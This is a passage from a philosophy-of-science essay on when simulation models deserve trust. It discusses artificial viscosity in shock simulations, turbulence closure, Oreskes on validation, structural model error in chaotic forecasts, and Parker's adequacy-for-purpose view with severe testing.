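Much of the appeal of demanding known laws comes from a picture of physics in which a few exact laws hold everywhere. Physicists derive a system's behaviour from these laws and its starting state, without adjusting anything to get the right answer, and then test the result so precisely that an error would be obvious.

Some predictions in physics do rest on known laws. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravitation and small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Physicists have since calculated the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion, and the result agrees with experiments, although the calculation needs a measured constant as input.

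Most simulation models combine known laws with further assumptions. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of air and water, apply Newton's second law to a fluid and add an assumption about its viscosity, or internal friction. Physicists can derive these equations from the behaviour of molecules only if the flow changes little over the distance a molecule travels between collisions. In a shock wave, the flow changes a great deal over that distance, so the derivation fails there.

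### A false term that gives the right answer

A shock wave is a front at which the pressure, density and speed of a gas change almost at once, for example around an explosion. In ordinary air a strong shock is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, so in a simulation with cells 1 cm wide the whole change takes place inside a single cell. Formulas that assume gradual change between cells then overshoot, producing ripples behind the front that do not occur in real gas. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning (2022), in *Artificial Viscosity*, recount that early programmers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, dealt with this by tracking each shock, which needed constant human attention.

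In March 1944 the physicist Rudolf Peierls suggested a way round the problem in a letter to John von Neumann. Real viscosity gives a shock its small thickness, so a program that pretended the viscosity was much larger would produce a thicker shock. Robert Richtmyer worked out a suitable formula in a secret report of 1948, which Margolin and van Buren (2024), in *Richtmyer on Shocks*, have since reprinted with notes. Two years after the report, von Neumann and Richtmyer, in *A Method for the Numerical Calculation of Hydrodynamic Shocks*, made the idea public. In modern notation the program adds to the pressure a term

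q = c ρ (Δx)² (du/dx)²

where ρ is the density of the gas, Δx is the width of a cell, du/dx is the rate at which the speed changes with distance, and c is a number that the user sets, usually at about 2. With that value the shock spreads over three or four cells, which is wide enough for the program to handle.

The term must also have little effect elsewhere. *Astrophysical Smooth Particle Hydrodynamics* (2009) lists this among von Neumann and Richtmyer's requirements, and squaring the rate of change achieves it. In air with a density of 1.2 kg per cubic metre, a speed difference of 1 m/s between neighbouring cells gives a q of 2.4 pascals, which is negligible. A difference of 100 m/s gives 24,000 pascals, about a quarter of atmospheric pressure.

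The pressure q is false, and inside the shock it is large. The results are still reliable because of what happens on either side. For an observer who moves with a steady shock, gas flows in at one side at speed v₀ and out at the other at speed v₁. Conservation of momentum requires that p + q + ρv² have the same value all the way through. Some distance from the front the speed no longer changes, so q is zero there, and therefore

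p₀ + ρ₀v₀² = p₁ + ρ₁v₁²

The false term has dropped out. Conservation of mass and energy give two similar equations, and together these *jump conditions* determine the state of the gas behind the shock. When air meets a shock at twice the speed of sound, its pressure rises by a factor of 4.5 and its density by a factor of about 2.7. These increases do not depend on the viscosity, as William Rankine knew in 1870.

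Winsberg uses artificial viscosity to argue that a model can owe its success to a part that is not even roughly true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, artificial viscosity is a fiction because modellers include it to make the model as a whole reliable enough, and nobody offers it as a good enough description of the shock. This is a difficulty for the no-miracles argument, because a proof that the error cancels out explains the model's success without that part being true.

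The proof also shows where the model should not be trusted. The model gets the thickness of the shock front wrong by a factor of many thousands, so it is unsuitable for studying a chemical reaction inside the front. The jump conditions also require a steady shock, and a shock crossing a grid of unevenly sized cells is not steady. William Noh showed in 1978 that gas becomes too hot when a simulated shock bounces off a wall, and that the error comes from the altered equations themselves, so solving them more accurately would not remove it.

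Someone who thinks trust must rest on known laws might reply that the false term is temporary, because users can make its influence as small as they like by refining the grid, as von Neumann and Richtmyer pointed out. Shrinking the cells from 1 cm to 1 mm, for example, thins the front from 3 or 4 cm to 3 or 4 mm. But refining the grid forever would lead back to equations that are themselves wrong about shocks. Richard Becker doubted in 1922 that the Navier–Stokes equations could describe the inside of a shock, and measurements half a century later found real shocks to be about twice as thick as the equations imply. Physicists still have no generally accepted replacement that treats the gas as a continuous fluid.

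Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning reply, more convincingly, that the term is less fictional than it looks. When physicists average the Navier–Stokes equations over a small volume, such as a grid cell, a term of Richtmyer's form appears without anyone adding it. This is a partial gain for the theory. The derived coefficient is a quarter, far below the 2 or so that users normally choose. The derivation also rules out a second, linear term that Rolf Landshoff added in 1955 to suppress the remaining ripples. Landshoff's theoretical argument for that term contained serious mistakes, but his simulations worked, and programmers still use it.

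### Turbulence and its fitted constants

Averaging causes more trouble in turbulence, the irregular swirling of most fast or large flows. Engineers usually want the average flow, for example to find the mean force of the air on a wing, and lack the computing power to simulate every eddy. So they average the equations, which contain products of speeds. Suppose the speed at some point is 8 m/s half the time and 12 m/s the other half. The mean speed is 10, and its square is 100, but the mean of the squares is (64 + 144)/2, or 104. If the speed alternated between 5 and 15, the mean would still be 10, but the mean of the squares would be 125. The averaged equations therefore contain terms that the average flow does not determine.

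Engineers can derive an equation for the missing terms, but it contains averages of three speeds multiplied together, and the equation for those contains averages of four. This is the *closure problem*. To end the sequence, engineers have to make an assumption that does not follow from the laws.

Modelers often assume that eddies mix momentum much as viscosity does, only far more strongly. In the widely used k-epsilon model, this "eddy viscosity" is 0.09 k²/ε, where k is the energy of the eddies per kilogram and ε is the rate at which that energy turns into heat. Two more equations, with constants that include 1.44 and 1.92, describe how k and ε change. Brian Launder and his colleagues chose these values in the 1970s by fitting simple laboratory flows, such as turbulence dying away behind a mesh of bars.

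The constants work well for many flows that nobody used to fit them, which suggests that the formula captures something real, but they are not constants of nature. With the standard values, the model gives roughly the right spread for a jet of air from a long slot but overestimates the spread of a jet from a round hole by up to about 40%. If engineers adjust a constant to suit round jets, the model gets slot jets wrong, although Newton's second law holds in both. Engineers know when to expect these errors because people have tested the model on both kinds of jet.

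### Laws that do not yield predictions

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that knowing the laws can fall short for a deeper reason than limited computing power, which might seem to be the obstacle in turbulence. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from those laws, because large collections of particles behave in new ways that take new ideas to understand.

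Anderson's simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. According to quantum mechanics, a state of the molecule that stays the same over time can't be lopsided. The nitrogen passes through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule is symmetrical. Phosphine, a similar molecule twice as heavy, turns inside out at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns inside out, so chemists can ignore the symmetry. Anderson challenged his readers to predict ammonia's behaviour from the fundamental laws without first assuming that the molecule is a pyramid.

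Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some very cold materials, is a larger example. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. During that time, in 1935, Fritz and Heinz London wrote down equations for how a superconductor pushes out a magnetic field. The equations were good, but the Londons based them on experiments and inspired guesswork and did not derive them from quantum mechanics. Physicists did not explain superconductivity from quantum mechanics until 1957, so someone who trusted only what physicists could derive would have had to wait until then to trust the equations.

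Anderson took for granted that the fundamental laws are true. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright questioned even that in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). Newton's law of gravitation implies that two electrons attract each other, but they fly apart because the electric force between them is about 4 × 10⁴² times stronger. The law is therefore false as a description of how bodies move whenever another force is acting, which is nearly always. Adding the condition "if there are no forces other than gravity" makes it true, but then it applies to almost no real situation.

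The usual answer is that each law gives one contribution and physicists add them up. This works for two electrons. Cartwright replied that in many cases nobody has a rule for adding up the causes. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she borrowed Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blown by the wind in a square in Vienna. Physicists have never calculated its path from the laws of motion, though they may believe that some calculation would give it. She concluded that the evidence for exact laws comes from places such as laboratories and the solar system, where people or nature have kept other influences out. Extending those laws to everything else is, in her view, an act of faith.

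Cartwright's conclusion goes too far. Engineers regularly find that Newton's second law holds in messy conditions when they can measure all the forces, and no one has observed a banknote violating it. But her argument weakens the claim that laws can be trusted in unobserved conditions. Even with an exact law, making a prediction requires knowing everything else that affects the outcome, which the law does not specify.

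### What the laws still contribute

Defenders of known laws can concede that physics simulations rely on approximations and still argue that theory controls those approximations. Direct simulations, which compute every eddy without a closure formula, are the best example. The computation they require grows roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number, a measure of how far a flow's momentum outweighs its viscosity, so a tenfold increase in that number requires about a thousand times as much computation. Researchers cannot simulate a whole airliner this way, but they can simulate smaller flows and use the results to measure the errors in closure formulas. Schelling's model of segregation cannot be checked this way, because no one has more accurate equations for how people choose where to live.

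Conservation laws also limit how wrong a model can be. If the air above a town holds 30 mm of water, it cannot produce 200 mm of rain unless the wind brings in more. A model that conserves water will never forecast that much rain without the extra water, even with a crude formula for rain and in weather unlike any on record. Most weather models learned from data have no such limit built in.

But the limit applies only to totals. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning note that a program can add to one cell exactly the energy it removes from the next and still move the wrong amount between them. A weather forecast can conserve water while putting the right amount of rain in the wrong valley. An epidemic model keeps the number of people constant, which prevents it from showing more infected people than inhabitants but rules out very little else. Conservation helps most when the quantity of interest is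 closely tied to the conserved one, as the pressure behind a shock is.

### The form of the demand that survives

Requiring a complete derivation from known laws is too strict, because it would rule out weather forecasts, most aircraft design, and the Londons' equations. A weaker requirement, that every trustworthy model contain some well-established theory, also fails, at least for prediction in familiar conditions. ECMWF's learned model forecasts very well with none of the equations of motion written into it.

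Tan Nguyen, in *Using Computer Simulations for Hypothesis-Testing and Prediction*, argues that whether a simulation needs theory depends on its purpose. Suppose neuroscientists build two models of working memory, one in which neurons keep firing to hold an item and one in which the connections between neurons change. If the second fits the data better, that supports the changing-connections account only if both models are right about how neurons work in general. Otherwise, the better fit may be due to a mistake that both models share. Nguyen holds that prediction needs no such assumptions, since neural networks succeed without them. The argument about hypothesis testing is convincing, but the argument about prediction rests largely on tasks such as image recognition, where new cases look much like old ones, so it does not address Lucas's problem.

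For predictions about changed conditions, the modeller still needs a reason to believe that the relations behind the prediction will hold after the change. A law can provide one, but so can a proof like the one for artificial viscosity, or experiments in which somebody makes the change and observes the result. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they were right to trust it because they had seen what happened when patients took it. Users of the Phillips curve had no such evidence about the effects of intervening.

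This demand can still rule out models with excellent records. It would have ruled out the formula u = 7 − 0.5π as a guide to policy, however long its predictions had been correct. It is also hard to meet outside the laboratory, where a modeller may know exactly which laws apply to a river basin but not what else is affecting the water.

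## The view that models of open systems cannot be validated by success

Hydrologists have known the law describing how water seeps through sand since the 1850s, but they still find it hard to forecast a water table. In the 1980s this difficulty became a political problem in the United States, because the Department of Energy was considering Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a burial site for nuclear waste and had to estimate where groundwater might carry the waste. The department defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can determine this for any model of a natural system, however well its output matches the observations.

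They also said that verifying such a model, by which they meant proving it true, is impossible. They did not object to the engineers' check against known solutions, which they preferred to call benchmarking.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that natural systems are open. A system is closed, in this sense, only if its description includes everything that could affect the outcome. Suppose a writer promises to stay home and work if it rains. It rains, but the writer is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete, because it left out emergencies. A mathematical proof can be complete in this way, but a model of a river basin always omits something.

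Modellers also lack much of the information their models need. A groundwater model divides the ground into blocks that may be tens of metres or kilometres across, and needs a value for how easily water passes through each one. Hydrologists usually measure this on a much smaller scale, and they generally don't know how the small-scale values relate to the value for a whole block. Drilling more holes can change the flow they are trying to measure, and they would have to dig up the whole region to know every value perfectly.

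Because so many inputs are uncertain, different models can fit the same data, and two errors in one model can cancel. Agreement with observations therefore doesn't show that the model is right. Concluding that it does is a logical fallacy, like inferring that it must be raining because someone who stays home when it rains is at home.

A small example shows how errors cancel. A strip of sand 2 km wide lies between a rock ridge and a river. Rain soaks into the sand at a rate R and seeps towards the river, and T measures how easily the sand carries the water. Once the water table has settled, its height above the river at the foot of the ridge is

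h = R L² / (2T)

where L is the width of the strip. The true values are 1 mm a day for R and 500 m² a day for T, so h is 0.001 × 2,000² / (2 × 500), or 4 m. A hydrologist overestimates both and uses 2 mm and 1,000 m². The model also gives 4 m, and since only the ratio of R to T matters, it is right at every other point on the strip too. Then the town sinks a row of wells along the ridge and pumps out 0.5 m³ a day for each metre of the row. This lowers the water table there by 0.5 × L/T, which is 2 m in reality but only 1 m in the model.

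| Situation | Real height at the ridge | Height in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rain | 4 m | 4 m |
| Long dry spell, half the rain soaking in | 2 m | 2 m |
| Normal rain, with pumping | 2 m | 3 m |

The model passes a test in the dry spell, which looks like a test under new conditions, but fails as soon as somebody pumps groundwater. More readings of the settled water table would not have revealed the mistake, but one measurement of the flow into the river would have, because the modelled flow is twice the actual flow. Oreskes and colleagues wrote that modellers *often* have no way of knowing that errors have cancelled. When they can find out, they may need a different kind of measurement rather than a longer record.

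### How much the argument proves

The purely logical part of the argument is not specific to simulation. Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can prove any scientific hypothesis true, so Newton's laws fail by the same standard. They also accept that observations can confirm a model by degrees, and that more numerous and varied successes make the model more likely to be sound. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a town needs a high probability rather than proof. The philosopher Wendy Parker similarly replies that modellers should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not whether it is true.

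The premises about inputs and cancelling errors are more serious objections, because they give a reason to expect that a good fit is weak evidence even of probable success. Modellers commonly adjust a groundwater model to one part of the data and then test it on the rest. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually does badly on the test and the modellers adjust it again, so the test data also become fitting data. More directly, a review of five groundwater models that hydrologists had checked against later events found that none had predicted the future accurately. Typically the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen some change. Five cases are too few to establish a general failure rate, but people had relied on these models.

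### Where prediction has worked

Oreskes argues in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science* that successful predictions are rarer than people think and have mostly come from short-term, repetitive systems with a few measurable variables. Eclipses fit this description best. An astronomer needs the sizes and positions of three bodies, whose sizes hardly change and whose movements recur. Even in these systems, success usually came after people had corrected their models in response to failed predictions.

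Weather forecasting fits less well, since the ECMWF model tracks several variables in about 900 million boxes. Oreskes attributes its success to practice. The US National Weather Service was issuing about 10 million forecasts a year, and forecasters could learn from each mistake within days. This suggests that having few variables helps but isn't required. Eclipses and weather events both recur, and people repeatedly check predictions against them. Predictions about a repository that has to hold waste for 10,000 years can't be checked in this way.

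Adding detail to a model is not a reliable substitute for this practice. Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox", in which each process that modellers add for realism brings new uncertain numbers and makes it harder to tell what a successful test has shown. She cites Robert O'Neill's 1973 analysis of ecological models, in which he found that extra variables reduced systematic bias but their measurement errors accumulated.

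Oreskes's most difficult example for anyone who trusts predictive success is Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. It predicted the positions of the planets more accurately than Copernicus's system did, until Johannes Kepler replaced circular orbits with ellipses. She concludes that predictive success alone is a weak basis for confidence. That is true of confidence in the explanation, but an astronomer who only wanted to know where Mars would be next month was right to use Ptolemy's system.

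### A small error in the equations

In the groundwater example the equation was right and the numbers were wrong, so better numbers would have fixed the model. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, consider *structural model error*, an error in the form of the equations that no choice of numbers can remove. They imagine an apprentice who forecasts the fish in a pond. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most that the pond can hold. The apprentice calculates next week's value with a formula called the logistic map:

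y = 4r(1 − r)

Frigg and colleagues write the true rule as a longer formula, but with the setting they use it simplifies to

next week's r = y − 0.02 y(1 − y)

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week, and the error is never more than about 2% of the true value. But each week's result is the starting point for the next. If both rules start with the pond one-fifth full, they give these values:

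| Week | Apprentice's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

By week 8 the apprentice expects the pond to be less than half full, but it is nearly full. The logistic map is chaotic, and on average it doubles a small difference every week. An error of 0.005 that doubles seven times becomes 0.64, most of the range from 0 to 1.

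Chaos magnifies errors in the starting state, and forecasters allow for this by turning sets of runs, such as ECMWF's 50 additional forecasts, into probabilities. Frigg and colleagues tested whether this also protects against an error in the equations. They ran 1,024 starting points through both rules and compared where the points ended up. The two sets overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then the apprentice's probabilities were misleading, because they ruled out what was actually going to happen. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise from 2,048 different starts, the apprentice's probabilities at eight weeks were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the two were about as far apart as in the first run.

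Even the four-week forecasts were worse than they looked. In a further simulation, the apprentice opens a casino and sets the odds from those forecasts. Nine gamblers bet by simple fixed rules and have no information that the casino lacks. Frigg and colleagues ran this simulation 2,048 times, starting the casino with £1 million each time, and its money never lasted longer than about 40 rounds.

### How far the example generalises

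To connect their one-variable pond example to the atmosphere, Frigg and colleagues turned to the mathematics of *structural stability*. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small enough change in its equations is guaranteed to change its behaviour only slightly. Mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property, and Frigg and colleagues concluded that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should have to show that it is structurally stable. They admitted that they knew of no rigorous proof that probability forecasts diverge in systems without structural stability.

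Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, replied that this is an argument by analogy and that most of its claims are overstated. One important difference is that a climate projection estimates how averages would change if, for example, carbon dioxide rose, rather than following today's weather forward for decades. The pond example offers some support for this reply, because the two sets of points looked similar again after 16 and 32 weeks. The apprentice would have been roughly right about how often the pond is nearly full, and wrong only about when. Frigg and colleagues answered that nobody should expect this in general, and that the climate does not settle into a fixed pattern as the pond does. They are right that an error in the equations can distort averages too. Winsberg and Goodwin's reply shows that the pond is not evidence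 against climate averages, but modellers still need other evidence that the averages are right.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) later extended the attack to weather forecasts in *An antidote for hawkmoths*. They point out that a system lacks structural stability if even one of the equations close to its own produces behaviour of a different kind. Instability therefore does not establish how most of the nearby equations behave, or how far and how fast their forecasts go wrong. The usual definition also requires different starting states to give different results, so it does not apply to the logistic map, which gives 0.84 for both a pond that is 30% full and one that is 70% full. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms and maintain that structural error limits what any structurally unstable model can forecast. On this point Nabergall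 and colleagues have the better case, because the lack of a guarantee that forecasts will stay close is not evidence that they will separate.

Nabergall and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the apprentice's rule was never close to the true one. The difference between the rules becomes large in their plot, but the plot runs from r = −2 to r = 3, which includes impossible values at which the pond would be less than empty or more than full. They have a better point when they ask why anyone should expect real modellers to make this particular kind of mistake. Still, any chaotic system will magnify small errors that the equations add at each step, much as it magnifies errors in the starting state.

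The replies leave intact the narrower claim that nearly correct equations do not guarantee nearly correct probabilities. The risk of misleading probabilities grows as forecasts reach further ahead and give more detail. Frigg and colleagues were mainly criticizing UKCP09, a British project that offered probabilities for such things as the temperature on London's hottest day in 2080. Climate scientists themselves have less confidence in local detail than in global averages.

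Regular scoring also reduces the danger. The apprentice went bankrupt partly because he never changed his method. A bookmaker who compared the odds with the results would soon notice that supposed hundred-to-one outcomes kept happening. Frigg and colleagues accept that modellers may be able to tell good forecasts from bad ones when a system keeps returning to similar states. Weather forecasters are in that position, unlike the designers of a nuclear repository.

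### Whether the parts of a model can earn credit separately

When a forecast fails, modellers need to know which part of the model to repair. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg have argued that modellers cannot find this out for complex climate models, so people have to accept or reject such a model as a whole. They give three reasons. The parts of the model constantly exchange results, so a mistake about clouds may show up as a wrong ocean temperature. Programmers add improvised fixes that make the whole model work better but have no clear justification of their own. Each new version also keeps old choices that have become hard to change.

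The groundwater model has the same problem on a small scale, because the readings confirmed only the ratio of R to T, not either value separately. Early tests of Copernicus's theory had the problem too. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift during the year. Astronomers did not find this shift, and many rejected the theory, but the mistake was in a different assumption, that the stars are fairly close.

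Astronomers did eventually find the fault, when Friedrich Bessel measured the shift of a star in 1838 with a much better instrument. Modellers also trace errors to their source in practice, as ECMWF did when it dealt with its stuck rain by changing the cloud and convection formulas. In 2007 Mark Rodwell and Tim Palmer showed how to do something similar for climate models. They ran versions of a model as weather forecasts from a known state and examined the first few hours, before errors in one part had time to spread to the others. This gave them grounds to reject a version with an altered convection formula, of a kind that had produced extreme warming in climate runs. Some of the interdependence that Lenhard and Winsberg describe may also come from the way scientists write software. If so, cleaner boundaries between the parts of a program would make the parts easier to test.

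Lenhard and Winsberg are therefore right about what overall success can show, but wrong if they mean that modellers have no other evidence. Modellers can also test parts of a model separately, though these tests have limits too. If two errors cancel, correcting only one makes the forecast worse, and a modeller who looks only at the forecast score will undo the correction.

### What the sceptics still allow

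Oreskes and colleagues still thought models were useful, mainly for guiding research, for example by showing which measurements are most needed or by challenging what people already believe. The hydrologist with the wrong values could run the model with several pairs of R and T that match the well measurements equally closely. The runs would give different predictions for pumping, which would be a reason to measure the flow into the river before the town drilled.

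Oreskes later accepted short-term predictions as tests of a model, but wanted scientists to replace long-range ones with "what if" scenarios. One of her examples is the 1997 flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The National Weather Service had issued two figures for the river's height, 47.5 and 49 feet, and the town prepared for up to 51. The river reached 54.11 feet and caused $1 billion to $2 billion in damage. She suggests people might have fared much better if the service had simply told them to prepare for unprecedented flooding.

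That might have helped, but a town building a flood wall still needs to know roughly how high to make it. "What if" scenarios are also no safer than forecasts. The groundwater model was wrong by a factor of two when used to predict what would happen if the town pumped. Its prediction was still right about the direction, which is enough for some decisions. Oreskes has also accepted some purely predictive uses of models. In *Models in the Geosciences*, Bokulich and Oreskes (2017) say that a model fitted to data can be useful for prediction even if it gives no insight into the processes behind the data.

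Frigg also denies that poor predictability excuses inaction on climate change. He and his colleagues suggest that people who must act on an imperfect model should stop treating its output as exact probabilities. In their example, the apprentice reopens the casino and assigns every event a probability of at least 20%, even if the model gives a lower one, so that no bet pays more than five times the stake. None of the nine gamblers could then keep winning. With a 10% minimum, one still did, and with a 5% minimum, two did. The apprentice could find a safe minimum only by trying several and seeing how the bets turned out, so even this cautious use of a model depends on a record of results.

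## The view that trust belongs to a model used for a purpose

The groundwater model with two cancelling errors gave correct predictions for the dry spell and wrong ones for the pumping, so the useful question is whether it is valid for a particular purpose. In *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, Parker (2009) proposed testing the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a given purpose. She argued that when the model's output fits the data, the fit may confirm this hypothesis but does not confirm the model itself.

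*Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) gives the main reason for this view, which is that modellers usually know from the outset that some of a model's assumptions are false. ECMWF's model, for example, assumes that every cloud over the sea has 50 droplets per cubic centimetre, which its scientists do not believe. If the model is a hypothesis about the atmosphere, they already know it is false, and no number of good forecasts can make it probable. But the hypothesis that the model predicts rain well enough for farmers to plan a harvest may well be true, and good forecasts are evidence for it.

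People who think predictive success confirms a whole model may also trust its other results, including those distorted by its simplifications. Parker (2017), in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, calls this "confidence creep" and suggests that testing whether a model is adequate for a purpose, instead of testing the model itself, can help prevent it.

### Adequate for whom, and how

A model can be adequate in a single instance or for a type of use. It is adequate in a single instance if using it then achieves the purpose. Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker point out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* that a model which correctly predicted one heatwave was adequate in this sense even if it misses most others. More often, people want to know whether a model is adequate for a type of use, meaning that using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose.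 How likely success must be depends partly on how much is at stake.

Parker specifies a type of use by its users, their method and the circumstances. Together with the purpose and the target (the system that the model represents), these determine which features the model needs. In one of her examples, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes along a coast, to predict whether the surge will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. They use the model in their usual way, in a climate like today's and with the power on.

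Suppose the hazardous level is 3 m and the model has forecast six storms. The forecasters want a warning, while engineers want the water height to within 0.4 m to estimate the damage.

| Storm | Forecast surge | Actual surge | Right about the 3 m level? | Within 0.4 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 m | 1.6 m | yes | no |
| B | 1.5 m | 2.0 m | yes | no |
| C | 2.6 m | 2.7 m | yes | yes |
| D | 3.8 m | 3.5 m | yes | yes |
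| E | 5.6 m | 4.5 m | yes | no |
| F | 6.4 m | 5.0 m | yes | no |

The model was right six times out of six for the forecasters and twice out of six for the engineers. It overestimates large surges and underestimates small ones, but its errors near 3 m are too small to affect a warning at that level. A port that floods at 1.8 m could not rely on the model for warnings, because it would have missed storm B.

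The engineers may not need another model. If they multiply each forecast by 0.6 and add 1.1 m, all six come within 15 cm of the actual surge. Weather forecasters routinely correct known biases in this way. Using the model with this correction may make it adequate for the engineers' purpose without changing its equations. They would have to check the correction on other storms, because they chose it to fit these six.

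Users and circumstances can matter as much as the method. A model with very accurate equations may be useless for explaining something if the equations are too complex for its users to find the explanation in them. A delicate physical model may fail in a classroom because the floor vibrates. Parker argues that it is not unfair to call an accurate model inadequate because of its users or surroundings, since the judgment applies only to that use and the best remedy may be to change something other than the model.

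Her main real-world example is a model that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to 2100. The model had to run fast enough for planners to explore many policies within a five-year programme, so a slower, more detailed model could have been less useful to them. For a key set of lakes, Haasnoot's team checked whether the model put the water on the correct side of the level at which serious damage begins. They did not require an exact match with past water levels.

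### Whether the model itself earns credit

Parker's 2009 paper was a reply to the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, and both papers appeared in *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker 2009). Lloyd regards a climate model as a hypothesis about how the climate works and argues that a good fit with observations confirms the model itself. She thinks people underrate the variety of the evidence. Peter Gleckler and colleagues had found in 2008 that a model which simulates one variable accurately usually does not simulate another equally well, so success on a second variable adds to the evidence from the first. Models have also reproduced changes in the height of the tropopause, the top of the lower atmosphere, although modellers do not use those changes to develop or tune the models.

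To see how strong her argument is, suppose a sound model has an 80% chance of matching any given record, an unsound one has a 40% chance, and the matches are independent. Each match then doubles the odds that the model is sound. If the odds start out even, one match raises the probability that the model is sound to 67%, two to 80%, and five to 97%.

The calculation is correct, but its result depends on what "sound" means. If a sound model is one whose assumptions are all true, the probability starts at zero and stays there. If a sound model is one that gets the important things right, we have to specify what they are important for, and the hypothesis becomes one like Parker's, that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Lloyd comes close to accepting this, since she assumes that people will judge a model's adequacy relative to their purposes.

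They differ more about how far success in one use supports trust in another. Lloyd thinks that models that can simulate both the last ice age and the present should be better able to project the future. Parker partly agrees in her section of the paper with Gramelsberger and Lenhard. She accepts that a broad range of successes makes it more likely that the equations roughly capture the processes at work, at least on some scales, but a new purpose may depend on other processes or on finer detail.

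One of Lloyd's own examples supports Parker here. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl examined 11 climate models that all simulated twentieth-century warming well. They differed by up to a factor of two in climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes, and by up to a factor of three in the effect of aerosols, which are small particles in the air. Lloyd follows Kiehl in arguing that these differences do not rule out using the models for projections, because greenhouse gases will matter far more in future. That is a good defence of using the models to show that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but a poor one of relying on any single model for the amount of warming. If one model gives 2 degrees for a doubling and another gives 4, at least one of them is wrong.

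### Tests that an inadequate model would fail

A hypothesis about adequacy still needs a good test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a result supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a *severe test*, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Parker (2008) argues in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens* that applying Mayo's ideas could greatly improve how modellers evaluate simulations.

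Suppose the surge model correctly predicted whether the water would exceed 3 m in 95 of 100 past forecasts. If only five of those surges exceeded 3 m, this is weak evidence, because a program that always printed "safe" would also have scored 95. For a more severe test, the forecasters could pick 20 storms with surges between 2 and 4 m and require at least 18 correct answers. If the storms are independent, a model that is right 95% of the time in such conditions has a 92% chance of passing, while one that is right only 70% of the time has less than a 4% chance. Passing this test would be better evidence than the 95 correct forecasts because an inadequate model would probably fail it.

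Modellers often present a much weaker comparison, placing a map of the model's output next to a map of the observations. Two maps of average temperature will look alike for almost any climate model, since even a bad one makes the tropics hot and the poles cold. An error of two degrees may be hardly visible on such a map, though it could decide whether a crop survives. Nobody has said in advance how different the maps would have to look for the model to fail, or how often an inadequate model's map would look just as close to the observations. The maps may help a modeller spot a gross mistake, but they are not a severe test of anything more specific.

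A climate model that is too sensitive to carbon dioxide can easily pass a test in today's climate, but is much more likely to fail in a very different one. The Community Earth System Model 2 (CESM2), an American climate model, had this fault, but the standard set of simulations did not reveal it. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fault was discovered when Jiang Zhu and colleagues used CESM2 to simulate the last ice age and the simulation became unstable. The previous version of the model had not had this problem.

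Evaluators can find it hard to say what result a severe test should require. If a model's forecasts are good because every part of it is nearly right, its winds should match the observed winds. But if the forecasts are good because errors in the winds offset errors elsewhere, the winds should not match, and a poor match is no evidence against the model's adequacy. Parker concludes that evaluators often need a hypothesis about *how* the model succeeds before they can interpret a test of one part.

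Parker also leaves open how to combine the results of several tests. Haasnoot's team answered yes to a series of questions about their model and declared it fit for purpose, but did not explain why those answers were enough. In her 2020 paper, Parker mentions severe testing only as one possible approach to evidence, alongside the Bayesian approach of adjusting probabilities. She therefore explains what evaluators should test more fully than how much evidence they need.

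### A purpose that nobody has tried

One objection is that people often need a model most for a new purpose. Suppose a town wants to use the surge model to design a wall for 2080, when the sea will be higher and there will be a new harbour. Nobody has observed a storm in those conditions. If past successes support only the model's adequacy for past purposes, the town has no evidence that the model is adequate for designing the wall. If they support more than that, they seem to justify the general trust in the model that Parker rejects.

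Parker accepts that direct tests are often impossible or undesirable. For example, directly testing a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor would require a breach. But scientists can test the model indirectly, on the spread of other materials in other places, and then allow for the differences. If those places were flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor. Parker admits that it can be very hard to judge how much evidence such a test provides.

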